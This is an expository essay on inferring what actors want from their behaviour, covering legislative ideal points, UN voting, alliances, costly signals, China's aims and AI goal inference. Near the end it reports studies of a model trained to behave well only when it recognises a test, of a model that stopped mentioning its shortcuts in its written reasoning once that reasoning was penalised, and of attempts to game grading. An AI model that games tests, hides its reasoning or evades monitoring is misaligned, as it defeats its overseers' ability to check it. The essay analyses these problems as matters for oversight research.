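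The analyst looks for the ideal point that makes all of a legislator's votes most probable. If votes on the second bill, whose midpoint is 0.8, are as noisy as votes on the first, a legislator at 0.6 has a 62 per cent chance of voting yes on the first and no on the second. The chance is 21 per cent for a legislator at either 0.2 or 1.0. These two votes therefore favour 0.6 over either alternative by about three to one, and several hundred votes can narrow the range of plausible ideal points considerably.

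In practice, the analyst doesn't know the bills' positions. NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s, estimates the positions of bills and legislators together. It starts with a rough guess at the legislators' ideal points, finds the bill positions that make the recorded votes most probable, uses those to improve the ideal points, and repeats until the estimates settle. This works because the same legislators keep voting together. If Brown often votes with Ames against Clark, and often with Clark against Ames, but Ames and Clark never vote together against Brown, then Brown belongs in the middle.

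Bayesian versions, such as the one Joshua Clinton, Simon Jackman and Douglas Rivers published in 2004, usually assume that dislike grows with the square of distance. NOMINATE uses a bell-shaped curve that flattens out, so a legislator far from both options is nearly indifferent between them, whereas under the squared version she has the strongest preference of any legislator.

### What the scale means

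Moving every legislator and every bill 3 units to the right leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, and so does reversing the whole line. Stretching the line also leaves them unchanged if the noise is adjusted to match. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero, the unit and the direction by convention. Analysts add labels such as "liberal" and "conservative" afterwards, by looking at who is at each end.

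Votes also can't separate a large policy change that legislators judged carelessly from a small one that they judged carefully, though they can locate the midpoint between the old and new policies. A bill that moves policy from 0.3 to 0.5 with noise of 0.1 has the same α and μ as the one that moved it from 0.2 to 0.6 with noise of 0.2. The estimated distances between legislators depend on the assumed noise too. If everyone voted with perfect consistency, the votes would reveal little more than the legislators' order.

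Bateman and Lapinski criticise two further assumptions in DW-NOMINATE, the version that follows members of Congress over time. The model lets a member's position change only in a straight line, and it combines distinct policy areas into one ideology score.

### Bargains, parties and the agenda

The model treats every vote as sincere apart from random noise. Suppose a member at 0.1 votes for the bill at 0.6 because a colleague has promised to support a road in her district, a trade called *log-rolling*. With the same noise as before, the model gives her only a 12 per cent chance of voting yes, so her yes vote moves her estimated position to the right. If she always trades with the same party, her bargains look like sincere agreement with it, whereas trades with all sides look like random noise.

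Party pressure has a similar effect. A party that can punish rebels may get members at 0.3 and 0.9 to vote together on everything, and the analyst will then place them at the same point. James Snyder and Tim Groseclose proposed a partial remedy in 2000. Party leaders have little reason to pressure members when the result is not in doubt, so the analyst estimates positions from lopsided votes and then checks whether party membership still helps predict close votes after accounting for those positions.

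Whoever controls the agenda decides which differences between members can show up in the voting record. If the leadership allows votes only on bills with midpoints near 0.4, members at 0.6 and 1.0 will mostly vote alike, and the record will contain little evidence of how far apart they are.

Members may also vote for bills that have no chance of becoming law, to please their supporters. *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes* (2022) tested whether such votes distort the estimates for the US Congress, and found that members voted in much the same pattern whether or not a policy change was credible. This suggests that symbolic votes distort existing estimates little. The finding doesn't show that either kind of vote is sincere, because a member may feel the same pressure from her party or supporters in both.

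### Whether votes fit the model at all

Some combinations of votes are impossible under the spatial model, just as some sets of purchases violate GARP and so fit no stable ranking. Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, looked for such combinations among ordinary American voters, who often choose a president, a senator and a House member on the same day. They used NOMINATE scores to place the candidates on a plane, with economic conservatism on one axis and social issues on the other.

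In each race, a line halfway between the two candidates separates the ideal points of voters who should support one from those of voters who should support the other. Two crossing lines make four regions, one for each way of voting in two races, so any pair of votes fits the model. Three lines make at most seven regions, but there are eight ways of voting in three races, so at least one combination is impossible for anyone who votes purely by distance, wherever her ideal point is.

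Some voters cast that combination of votes in 2000, 2004 and 2008. Henry and Mourifié then let each voter weigh the two axes differently, which allows more combinations. For candidates who had never held office, they used whichever position in the candidate's party and district suited the model best. They still rejected the model at the 99 per cent level in all three elections.

Fitting the data required a term for qualities such as charisma and competence, which voters may value wherever a candidate stands. In one version, this term adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each candidate, and the smallest amount that worked was 0.19. The average squared distance between a Democratic and a Republican candidate was about four times as large. Ideology therefore mattered a good deal, but it could not fit the data alone. The required term shrank from one election to the next.

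The added term could represent anything that distance leaves out, including ignorance of the candidates' positions. If the analyst makes the term large enough, the model will fit any votes. The test also concerns voters choosing between people, and legislators choosing between policies may fit the model better.

A legislator may be conservative on defence and liberal on farming. Analysts could estimate a separate scale for each topic, but they would then have no way to compare the scales. A member who supports 70 per cent of defence bills and 40 per cent of farm bills may hold different views on the two subjects, or the farm bills may have been more extreme.

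Moser and colleagues handle this by estimating which members are *stayers*, with the same position on both topics, and which are *movers*. The stayers make the two scales comparable. If most members' support drops in the pattern that more extreme farm bills would produce, the model attributes the drop to the bills. If one member's support drops much more than that of members near her on the scale, she is probably a mover. Earlier methods required the analyst to name the stayers in advance, but this one gives every member a prior probability of being a stayer and updates it using the votes. It therefore tests whether one ideal point describes a member on every issue, instead of assuming so.

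The method still needs enough members whose positions stay the same to work, and it doesn't show why a member's position changes. A member who votes further to the right on farming may believe in cheaper food, represent farmers, or be returning a colleague's favour.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly gives every member state one vote on a wide range of subjects, and scholars have long used its voting records to measure how similar states' foreign policies are. The simplest measure is how often two states vote alike, but this rate also depends on the agenda. Suppose two states agree on 60 of 80 resolutions. The next year the same 80 return, both vote as before, and they disagree on 20 new resolutions about a war. Their rate of agreement falls from 75 to 60 per cent, although neither state's views have changed.

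*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) estimates an ideal point for each state over time, from 1946 to 2012, on a single scale that reflects attitudes to the US-led international order. It treats yes, abstain and no as three ordered responses, and uses the content of resolutions to link one year to the next. When nearly the same resolution returns, the model can hold the resolution's position fixed, so a state that votes differently on it has probably changed its preferences. A run of new resolutions about a war instead reflects a change in the agenda.

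Voeten used repeated resolutions in the same way in Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S*, after the United States and other states began to vote together less often. In 2025 the United States switched its vote on 12 resolutions that it had voted on the year before, more than in any previous year. In 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, it switched on only four. Argentina also switched often, but most countries changed very little. The growing distance therefore came mainly from changes in how the United States voted.

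Resolutions on the war in Ukraine show how misleading raw totals can be.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022, after the invasion | 141 | 5 | 35 | For |
| February 2025 | 93 | 18 | 65 | Against |
| February 2026 | 107 | 12 | 51 | Abstained |

The first two rows come from The Diplomat's *How Did Asian Countries Vote in the 2025 UN Resolution* (2025) and the third from Kyiv Post's *US Abstains as UN Backs Ukraine on Invasion Anniversary*. The vote totals depend partly on what each resolution said. Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026) describes a gradual decline in support for Ukraine, from 141 votes to 79 in December 2025, but 107 states voted for a different text about two months later. Those 28 additional governments are unlikely to have changed their view of the invasion in that time.

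Even when a resolution is repeated, a state may switch its vote because its strategy has changed rather than its aims. The United States voted with Russia in February 2025, just after Trump had opened direct negotiations with Moscow (Fortune, 2025). The vote may have reflected a new view of the war or a wish not to annoy Russia during the talks. The talks can't easily explain switches on resolutions about other subjects, so those switches are better evidence that American policy had changed.

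Money can also influence votes. *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?* found that large, rich states make a small number of deliberate shifts, while poor states that receive aid change repeatedly on the same resolutions. This pattern is consistent with vote-buying. It is a problem for any method that uses repeated resolutions as fixed points of comparison, because the reward for supporting a resolution may change while its text stays the same.

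The voting record is also incomplete. In *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data*, Mesquita, Martins and Seabra (2022) point out that vote-based measures omit about two-thirds of what the Assembly produces, and they use the lists of states that sponsored each resolution as another source. Sponsoring a resolution takes more initiative than voting on it, but is just as open to bargaining.

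One scale may also not be enough. In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, Bailey and Voeten (2018) examined a second dimension, which divides richer northern states from poorer southern ones and depends partly on who sets the agenda. They advise scholars who study a single issue to tailor their estimates to that issue.

### Shared allies as a sign of shared interests

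Scholars have also inferred common interests from alliances. In the 1970s Bruce Bueno de Mesquita proposed comparing two states' commitments to every other state. He scored a defence pact 3, a promise of neutrality or non-aggression 2, a looser agreement to consult 1, and no commitment 0. He then compared the two states' scores using *tau-b*, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far two rankings agree.

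Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter objected in 1999 that agreement between rankings is different from similarity. They proposed a score called *S*, which in its simplest form is

S = 1 − 2 × (total difference in commitments ÷ largest possible difference).

The invented cases below show why the choice matters.

| Commitments to third states | tau-b | S |
|---|---|---|
| State A: 3, 3, 2, 2. State B: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.33 |
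| Each has one defence pact among 20 states, but with different partners | −0.05 | 0.80 |

In the first case, tau-b indicates perfect agreement because both states favour the same partners, although A has promised to fight for two of them and B has promised only to consult. S reflects this difference. In the second case, S indicates close similarity between two states with no ally in common, because neither has a pact with the other 18 states. Most pairs of states have no alliance, so S tends to be high for almost every pair. One remedy is to count only the agreement beyond what chance would produce, which reduces S in the second case from 0.80 to about −0.05.

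In *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, Gallop and Minhas describe S and the UN ideal points as the two most notable measures of what states want. They argue that both leave out higher-order effects, which are patterns involving more than two states at once, such as a tendency for a state's allies to ally with one another.

An alliance is a strategy, so a better formula can't remove Frieden's difficulty. States may ally because they fear the same neighbour even if they want quite different things, and may see no need for a treaty when their aims match. Frieden makes a related complaint about Stephen Walt's theory that states ally against threats. Walt's idea of a threat combines a rival's power with its aggressive intentions, so the theory can't show which one produced an alliance.

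### Peace by preference or from fear

A state may refrain from war because it wants peace or because it expects to lose. Signorino tried to separate these explanations with statistical models in which each side anticipates what the other will do.

Suppose a state can demand a neighbour's territory or leave things as they are, which is worth 0. The neighbour either yields to a demand or fights. An expansionist state gains 2 if the neighbour yields and loses 3 if it fights. A peaceful state has no wish to rule the territory and loses 2 either way. Both types of state choose noisily, following the Boltzmann form with β = 1.

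| Chance that the neighbour fights | Expansionist: value of demanding | Expansionist: how often it demands | Peaceful: value of demanding | Peaceful: how often it demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | −2 | 12 per cent | −2 | 12 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 1 | 73 per cent | −2 | 12 per cent |

Next to a neighbour that will probably fight, the two states behave identically. They differ only when the neighbour becomes likely to yield.

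The analyst works backwards, first using past demands to estimate how likely the other side is to fight, given its strength, its allies and other factors. Those probabilities go into the model of the state deciding whether to make a demand. The analyst then looks for the payoffs that make the whole record of demands, concessions and wars most probable.

An ordinary statistical comparison of wars with military strength can fail to reveal this logic. In the example, an expansionist state goes to war in 15 per cent of cases when its neighbour has a 20 per cent chance of fighting, 19 per cent when the chance is 50 per cent, and 10 per cent when it is 80 per cent. War is less common at either end of this range because a weak neighbour often yields and a determined one rarely receives a demand. Someone who fitted a straight line to these figures might conclude that the neighbour's resolve hardly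 matters.

These models need strong assumptions. The analyst has to know who moves first, which options each side has and how the noise is distributed. The analyst also needs something that changes the neighbour's response without changing what the territory is worth to the other state, as in the exclusion restrictions that economists use to estimate patience. An approaching election in the neighbouring state might have this effect if its government would lose office by yielding. The analyst usually also assumes that each state judges the other's likely response correctly, apart from noise, so a government that badly misjudges its rival, as Khrushchev misjudged the Americans in 1962, will look as if it wanted a confrontation.

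The models also hold preferences constant during the interaction. Lake and Powell call this a methodological bet, and accept that it is least useful when states and their surroundings shape each other. *Constructivists*, who think that states acquire their identities and interests by dealing with one another, expect such mutual influence to be common. Lake and Powell reply that if everything can change at once, there are too many unknowns to explain any particular outcome.

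### Concerns that nobody votes on

An ideal point locates an actor on the questions that divide the other voters. Suppose three of the 300 members of the national parliament come from the militia's valley. They care only about the shrine, and give their votes on everything else to whichever party will protect it. NOMINATE would place them near the party they vote with most often, or near the centre if they divide their votes between both sides. Adding a second or third dimension would probably not help, because analysts keep the dimensions that explain the most votes, and a dimension that matters only to three members explains very few.

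If the model predicts most members' votes correctly 90 per cent of the time but those of these three members only 60 per cent of the time, an analyst might notice and could look for what the badly predicted votes have in common. Estimates tailored to one issue, which Bailey and Voeten recommend, would be better if parliament had voted on the shrine often enough. But a small group seldom controls the agenda, and a party that depends on the three members may prefer to keep the shrine off it. The officials would then learn more from what the three ask for whenever a party needs their votes.

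## Weighing what the actor says and what it lets observers see

The militia's leaders have always said that they fight for the shrine. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely a militia with other aims would be to say the same. Suppose a militia that really cares about the shrine would say so with probability 0.95, and one that wants tolls would say so with probability 0.8, because the story pleases recruits and journalists. The statement then multiplies the odds that the militia cares about the shrine by 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2, so an official who thought this 10 per cent likely should now think it 12 per cent likely. If the militia instead gives up toll income for the shrine's sake, which a sincere militia would do with probability 0.6 and a toll-gathering one with probability 0.05, the odds are multiplied by 12, and the same official should move from 10 per cent to 57.

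By the same figures, he would have learned more if the leaders had never mentioned the shrine. A sincere militia would keep quiet about it with probability 0.05 and a toll-gathering one with probability 0.2, so silence would have cut the odds that the shrine was their real objective to a quarter of what they were.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when speaker and listener want somewhat different things. Suppose repairs to the shrine could cost anything from 0 to 100 bags of coins, and the capital thinks every figure equally likely. The capital wants to pay exactly what the repairs cost. The militia knows the cost and wants to be paid 10 bags more than that.

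The capital can't trust an exact figure, because a militia with a bill of 40 would ask for 50. But it can believe a vaguer statement that the damage is "light" (a bill below 30) or "heavy" (above 30), and pay the average for that category, which is 15 or 65. A militia with a bill of exactly 30 wants 40, and both payments are 25 away from that. With a smaller bill it does better by saying "light", and with a larger one by saying "heavy", so it tells the truth. If the militia wanted 25 or more bags above its bill, the capital could learn nothing from what it said about the damage.

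Cheap talk is most informative when the two sides want nearly the same thing. That fits Abrahms's reliance on terrorist groups' stated goals, since a group that wants a concession has reason to name the right one. In most disputes, the two sides' interests are further apart. James Fearon argued in 1995 that states have incentives to misrepresent what they would fight for, because a state that seems more determined gets a better bargain. Observers then can't tell an honest threat from a bluff by the words alone.

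To be convincing, a state has to do something that a bluffer would lose too much by doing. Fearon later distinguished two ways of doing this. A state can *sink costs*, by giving up something it won't get back whatever happens, or *tie its hands*, by arranging to be worse off later if it breaks its word. The militia sinks costs when it gives up tolls, and ties its hands when it swears an oath in front of its recruits.

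How much the officials ask the militia to give up matters. Suppose that convincing the capital would bring the militia a settlement worth 10. Closing the tollgate for a month is a loss of 3 to a militia that mainly wants to protect the shrine and 6 to one that mainly wants tolls, so either would do it. For two months the losses are 6 and 12, so only the militia devoted to the shrine would close the gate. For four months they are 12 and 24, so neither would. The officials should therefore ask for two months. A militia that wanted independence might also agree, so they would learn only that tolls weren't the militia's main aim.

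Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in 1970. *Signals* are words or acts that get their meaning from an understanding both sides share, and a deceiver can send them as easily as an honest actor. *Indices* are things that the observer believes are so closely tied to the actor's real aims or abilities that the actor could hardly fake them. The militia's speeches are signals, while its private account book is an index, at least until the militia discovers that the officials are reading it.

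An index's usefulness depends on how well the observer understands what it is connected with. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the example of domestic unrest. Observers who believe that leaders start wars to distract their own people will treat riots in a rival's cities as a warning of attack, while others will ignore them.

### What leaders and intelligence services relied on

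Yarhi-Milo wanted to know which evidence governments use to judge an adversary's intentions. If they follow the logic of costly signals, they should watch for acts such as invasions, withdrawals and binding treaties. If they judge by capabilities, they should watch the adversary's arsenal. She hypothesised that attention is selective. Leaders would favour evidence that fitted their expectations or that they found vivid, such as their impressions from meeting the other side's leader. Intelligence services would favour whatever they were best at measuring, usually weapons.

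She studied British views of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews. In each case she checked whether assessments changed when the supposed evidence changed, and whether people cited that evidence as their reason.

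Carter and his advisers interpreted the same Soviet acts differently. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had been the most suspicious from the start, and by early 1979 he was convinced Moscow was following a grand design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought it was taking opportunities as they arose. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December changed Carter's mind, but Vance kept his view and called the invasion an aberration. Yarhi-Milo thinks the invasion affected Carter so strongly in part because he believed he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, when they met six months earlier. None of the three cited the growth of Soviet forces to explain his judgement.

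Reagan began to change his view in 1987. The decisive events came in the spring of 1988, when Soviet troops started to leave Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and other reforms. These acts required sacrifices, but Reagan also cited his personal impressions of Gorbachev from four summits. He was also impressed that people whose names he had given Gorbachev began to receive exit permits, which required little sacrifice from Moscow. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the withdrawal nor an arms treaty on American terms meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs. Weinberger evidently thought an aggressive Soviet Union about as likely to do these things as a peaceful one. For an observer who thinks this, the factor is 1, however much the actor sacrificed.

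The intelligence services concentrated on weapons. American agencies that rated Soviet forces highly also expected more aggression. In their joint estimates, the agencies kept the old view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had abandoned it. Some of this reasoning was circular, because analysts relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

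These findings come from only three cases, each involving a Western democracy judging a dictatorship. The British result is also weaker evidence than the American ones, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the military chiefs had little reason to write about anything except weapons. And officials don't always write down the reasons that persuaded them.

### An aim that Germany stated openly

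Yarhi-Milo doesn't ask whether the observers were right, but later events leave little doubt in the British case. Hitler had written in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s that Germany must take land in the east, above all from Russia. By mid-1934 Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded from Hitler's writings, German broadcasts and teaching, and the militarisation of German society that Hitler meant to change the borders of eastern Europe soon. He urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves".

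Most of them preferred Hitler's assurances that his aims were limited. In March 1938 Neville Chamberlain, by then prime minister, argued that Hitler would not seize all of Czechoslovakia because his policy was to bring only Germans into the Reich. That September, after meeting Hitler, Chamberlain wrote that he had struck him as a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Six months later Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia.

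Chamberlain trusted what Hitler told him in private and discounted what Hitler told the Germans, when he should have done the reverse. Hitler would have promised restraint whether his aims were limited or he wanted time to rearm for expansion. But if his aims were limited, he would have had much less reason to tell the Germans that they needed other countries' land.

A single case can't establish how often leaders mean what they threaten. Sadat threatened war several times before he started one, and people remember *Mein Kampf* because Hitler acted on it. To find a general rule, an observer would also have to count the belligerent books by people who later took power and didn't carry out their threats.

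### What does China want?

In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) tried to infer Beijing's aims largely from its own words. They used 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, China's leader. Their main sources were *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the party magazine *Qiushi*, and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. They analysed, partly by computer, how these sources used the expressions "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States".

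They conclude that China is a status quo power that worries more about the stability of its regime than about expansion. In their view, its aims are clear, long-standing and limited to its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign economic relations. They argue that almost every major issue Beijing cares about dates back at least to the nineteenth century, so these aims did not grow with Chinese power.

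Kang and colleagues accept that the statements may be insincere, but argue that Beijing must at least want its own people to believe them, because it repeats them to children in primary school. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article in defence of the study, adds that a government will suffer politically if it visibly contradicts a story it has taught its citizens. This is Fearon's idea of tying one's hands. The constraint may be weak, though, because a government that controls the schools and newspapers can teach a new story, or describe a war as self-defence.

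In *Correspondence*, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) criticise the study in four letters to the journal that published it. In one, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) objects that the data show only what China says it wants. He points out that even what the government wants its people to believe can differ from what it believes itself. In another, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting mentions of the United States misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. For example, a national security document of May 2025 accuses "some countries" of waging tariff and technology wars against China.

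Critics also accuse the study of treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, according to Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*. Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu develops this objection in Asia Times, writing that Chinese officials never announce plans to carry out cyberattacks or hold foreigners as political hostages, although both happen. They may also keep quiet about a wish to dominate Asia because it sounds dishonourable. Silence about an aim is evidence against it only if an actor with that aim would probably have mentioned it, and few rising powers have announced that they wanted to dominate their neighbours.

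Pekingnology asks why sceptics treat Beijing's threats as sincere and its reassurances as lies. The sceptics have some justification for distrusting reassurances, since a government with large ambitions has as much reason to reassure its rivals as one with small ambitions. But threats can be insincere too. A government that would never fight over Taiwan might still threaten war to deter the island from declaring independence.

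Behaviour hasn't settled the dispute either. Roy emphasises that China enforces its old territorial claims more aggressively as it becomes stronger. A state would do that once it was able to, whether its ambitions were fixed or growing. New claims would be better evidence of growing ambitions. Roy reports modest ones, most notably in Bhutan, and thinks they are small because the old claims were already so large.

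Some readers interpret Chinese texts by asking whom each one is for. Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, object to analysts who infer the largest possible ambitions from China's capabilities. They recommend comparing what Beijing tells foreigners with what it tells its own people, and find the two consistent, with the survival of party rule as the first priority. *The use of so-called as a propaganda device in China* examined more than 45,000 articles by the state news agency Xinhua that used "so-called" or its Chinese equivalent to discredit an idea. The versions for domestic and foreign readers were broadly similar, although those for foreigners emphasised cooperation more.

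This similarity counts against the theory that Beijing invented its peaceful message just to lull foreigners, but the message could be false and still useful at home. It is harder to lie in texts that give instructions, because a leader who misled his own officials about his aims would risk having them work towards the wrong ones. The Scholar's Stage's *The World That China Wants (Part I)* argues that party leaders state their goals openly because they have to direct their officials.

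Scobell and He also apply their reading to the 2025 trade war. Washington expected tariffs of 125 per cent to make export-dependent China give in, but Beijing retaliated. Scobell and He attribute this to the Chinese leadership's fear of looking weak to its own public. The explanation fits, but they offered it after the event, and governments with quite different priorities also retaliate against tariffs.

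In the Pearls and Irritations article, Minran Liu asks those who believe China wants to dominate East Asia what evidence would change their minds. If they count China's military growth, its anger at American deployments and its fear of containment all as signs of ambition, they have assumed their conclusion. The same question applies to anyone who reads every Chinese reassurance as sincere.

### Actors that know someone is watching

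An actor that knows what observers look for can shape its behaviour, as well as its words, to mislead them. A militia that wants tolls might put more men at the shrine whenever an official visits. An honest militia might do the same out of politeness, so what the official sees is weak evidence of what happens on other days.

AI developers face this problem when they test a system that can recognise a test. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examines whether such a system's objective is identifiable from the test results alone. The paper defines a test as a finite set of possible exchanges between tester and system. A system is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on anything statistically related to the test, such as the style of the questions.

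Santos-Grueiro concludes that good behaviour in finite tests is not enough to identify an evaluation-aware system's objective. A system that always follows its developers' rules and one that follows them only when it sees signs of a test produce identical test results, so a perfect score does not show which of many possible systems was tested. To show that the second kind of system can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave this way. It complied perfectly when the prompt openly indicated an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

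Testing is finite, so it leaves some doubt about any system, whether or not the system can recognise a test. If the tests are a random sample of ordinary use, testers can calculate how much doubt remains. A system that misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 of them without a lapse. Evaluation awareness undermines this calculation because a system that recognises the tests can behave well in all 300 and still misbehave when users make the same requests.

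To escape detection completely, though, the system would need a clue that never failed during testing. Santos-Grueiro's definition of awareness requires only a correlation, which might be weak. Suppose the system recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, so that its rate of misbehaviour in tests falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The testers can still learn from testing, but they need about 3,000 conversations to be as confident as they would have been after 300.

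The argument also assumes that the possible objectives include ones that make a system behave well only when tested. It includes no estimate of how common these are, and the Llama model behaved as it did because Santos-Grueiro had trained it to. The argument also doesn't imply that a system that behaves differently when tested is trying to deceive anyone. Its good behaviour may simply fail to carry over to unfamiliar prompts. Santos-Grueiro notes that the test results would look the same either way.

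Finally, the argument assumes that testers see only the system's behaviour during tests. Santos-Grueiro thinks they need information beyond inputs and outputs, such as evidence about the system's internal workings. They could also monitor ordinary use, if the system couldn't tell when it was being watched. Or they could give copies of the system opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did.

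### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning for signs of what the model is pursuing. In Jervis's terms, this text can serve as an index as long as training doesn't reward or punish the model for what it writes there. Once training rewards or punishes the reasoning, the text becomes easier to shape and less informative.

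In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally fell on a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving.

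The change matters to anyone who relies on the reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Suppose a model that takes a shortcut doesn't mention it in its reasoning one time in ten, and a model that takes none never mentions one. Finding no mention of a shortcut then multiplies the odds that the model took none by 10. If the model doesn't mention its shortcut four times in ten, the factor falls to 2.5.

The model may not have meant to hide anything. A penalty on its written reasoning discourages it from mentioning shortcuts, whether or not the penalty also discourages it from taking them. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

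Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. A model that did not aim to interfere with monitoring would pass those tests, but so would one that did and recognised them as tests. The attempts to game its grading are stronger evidence about its objectives, because a model that aimed only to do its tasks properly would have had little reason to make them.

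## Checking the inferred objective against known truths and new behaviour

Officials who conclude that the militia fights for the shrine may never find out whether they are right. Researchers can measure how often such inferences are correct only when someone already knows the actor's objective, usually because that person gave it to the actor.

### Characters with assigned motives

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of the nine moral outlooks from Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. Some rooms held objects that tested the character's motivation. For example, a character who wanted wealth should take a heavy golden idol, while one in a hurry should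 leave it. Other rooms held moral dilemmas. The researchers then trained neural networks to identify each character's motivation and outlook from a record of its game, and tested the networks on new games.

The networks identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best network identified the outlook only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Putting dilemmas in 81 per cent of the rooms instead of 30 per cent, and recording the characters' questions, raised one kind of network's accuracy on outlooks only from 19 to 23 per cent.

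A motivation affects a character's actions repeatedly, so a character that wants wealth keeps picking up valuables. But several outlooks can lead to the same act. A character may free a captive out of compassion, because the law requires it, or to keep the balance between two factions. Betrayal and cruelty have fewer explanations, and the networks recognised evil characters more often (43 per cent on average) than good ones (31 per cent). Similarly, officials might establish that the militia wants the shrine safe without learning whether its members act from devotion or because they swore an oath.

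Behaviour may reveal more than the 34 per cent that Starace and Soule recovered, since they couldn't tell whether the rest of the information was absent from the records or their networks had failed to find it. The result for motivations probably overstates how well they can be inferred, because the researchers designed the objects to separate the four motivations and kept only games in which the character had mostly stayed in role. An objective that a model acquired in training might also be less obvious than a role it was told to play.

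The same networks did much worse on characters played by three other models, with accuracy falling to between 59 and 64 per cent for motivations and between 11 and 22 per cent for outlooks. They labelled 99 per cent of the characters played by Llama 3.3-70B as lawful good, although a blind judge found that this model played its roles as faithfully as the others. The networks had learned how one model expresses its motives, and nothing in their output showed when that no longer applied. The researchers didn't retrain them on the other models' games, so the motives in those games may be no harder to infer.

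### Inferring goals in controlled tasks

Observers also have trouble inferring a goal before the actor reaches it. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places. The pedestrians might wrongly believe that some of these places were closed. One observer used *inverse planning*, which means working out what goal would make the observed steps sensible. It was given a rough model of how the pedestrians chose their routes and a record of where each had gone before. It named the right destination 35 per cent of the time after seeing half the route, 68 per cent after nine-tenths, and 93 per cent after all of it. A neural network that had to learn how pedestrians move was about as accurate at the halfway point, but reached only 56 per cent after the full route.

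The network was poor at identifying which places a pedestrian wrongly believed were closed, scoring 33 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Yet a version that did not estimate the pedestrian's beliefs predicted destinations almost as well as the full network. An observer can therefore predict an actor well in familiar surroundings while knowing little about what it believes.

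*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines inverse planning with a language model. The language model reads a story, proposes a few things a character might believe or want, and estimates how likely each one makes the character's actions. The program then applies Bayes' rule. If the result is too uncertain, it adds another factor or an earlier event. In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge, and she goes on arranging them. The program first puts the probability that she believes the roses are fresh at 50 per cent. It then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Since she is using these roses for it, her goal suggests that she believes they are fresh.

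AutoToM correctly answered 81 per cent of the questions in five collections. GPT-4o, the language model it was built on, answered 63 per cent correctly on its own. GPT-4o is now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. AutoToM sometimes proposed irrelevant hypotheses or overlooked an important belief or goal.

Some studies measure a model's agreement with people instead of its accuracy. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people watched an agent begin to move building blocks and judged which of two structures it intended to build. The researchers' model closely matched these judgements, with a correlation of 0.88. But a model can agree with people by making the same mistakes, which is a particular risk when the actor isn't human.

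### Aims that the observer has to think of

Most of these tests supply a list of possible aims. Doering and colleagues tested their network on pedestrians with new preferences, but only among the same 24 places. Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing a strange aim, such as hunting for red ground, in *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*. They had 150 people watch a virtual monster that wanted to reach blue trees, red ground or the player's own character, and almost everyone learned something about its preference. But the researchers had told participants that the monster would care about one of these three things, whereas an official's list may omit the militia's real aim.

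Language models may have trouble with unfamiliar actors. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) tested several models on stories and found that they struggled most with goal-directed reasoning. Some models reasoned more accurately about a person than about an inanimate object in the same role.

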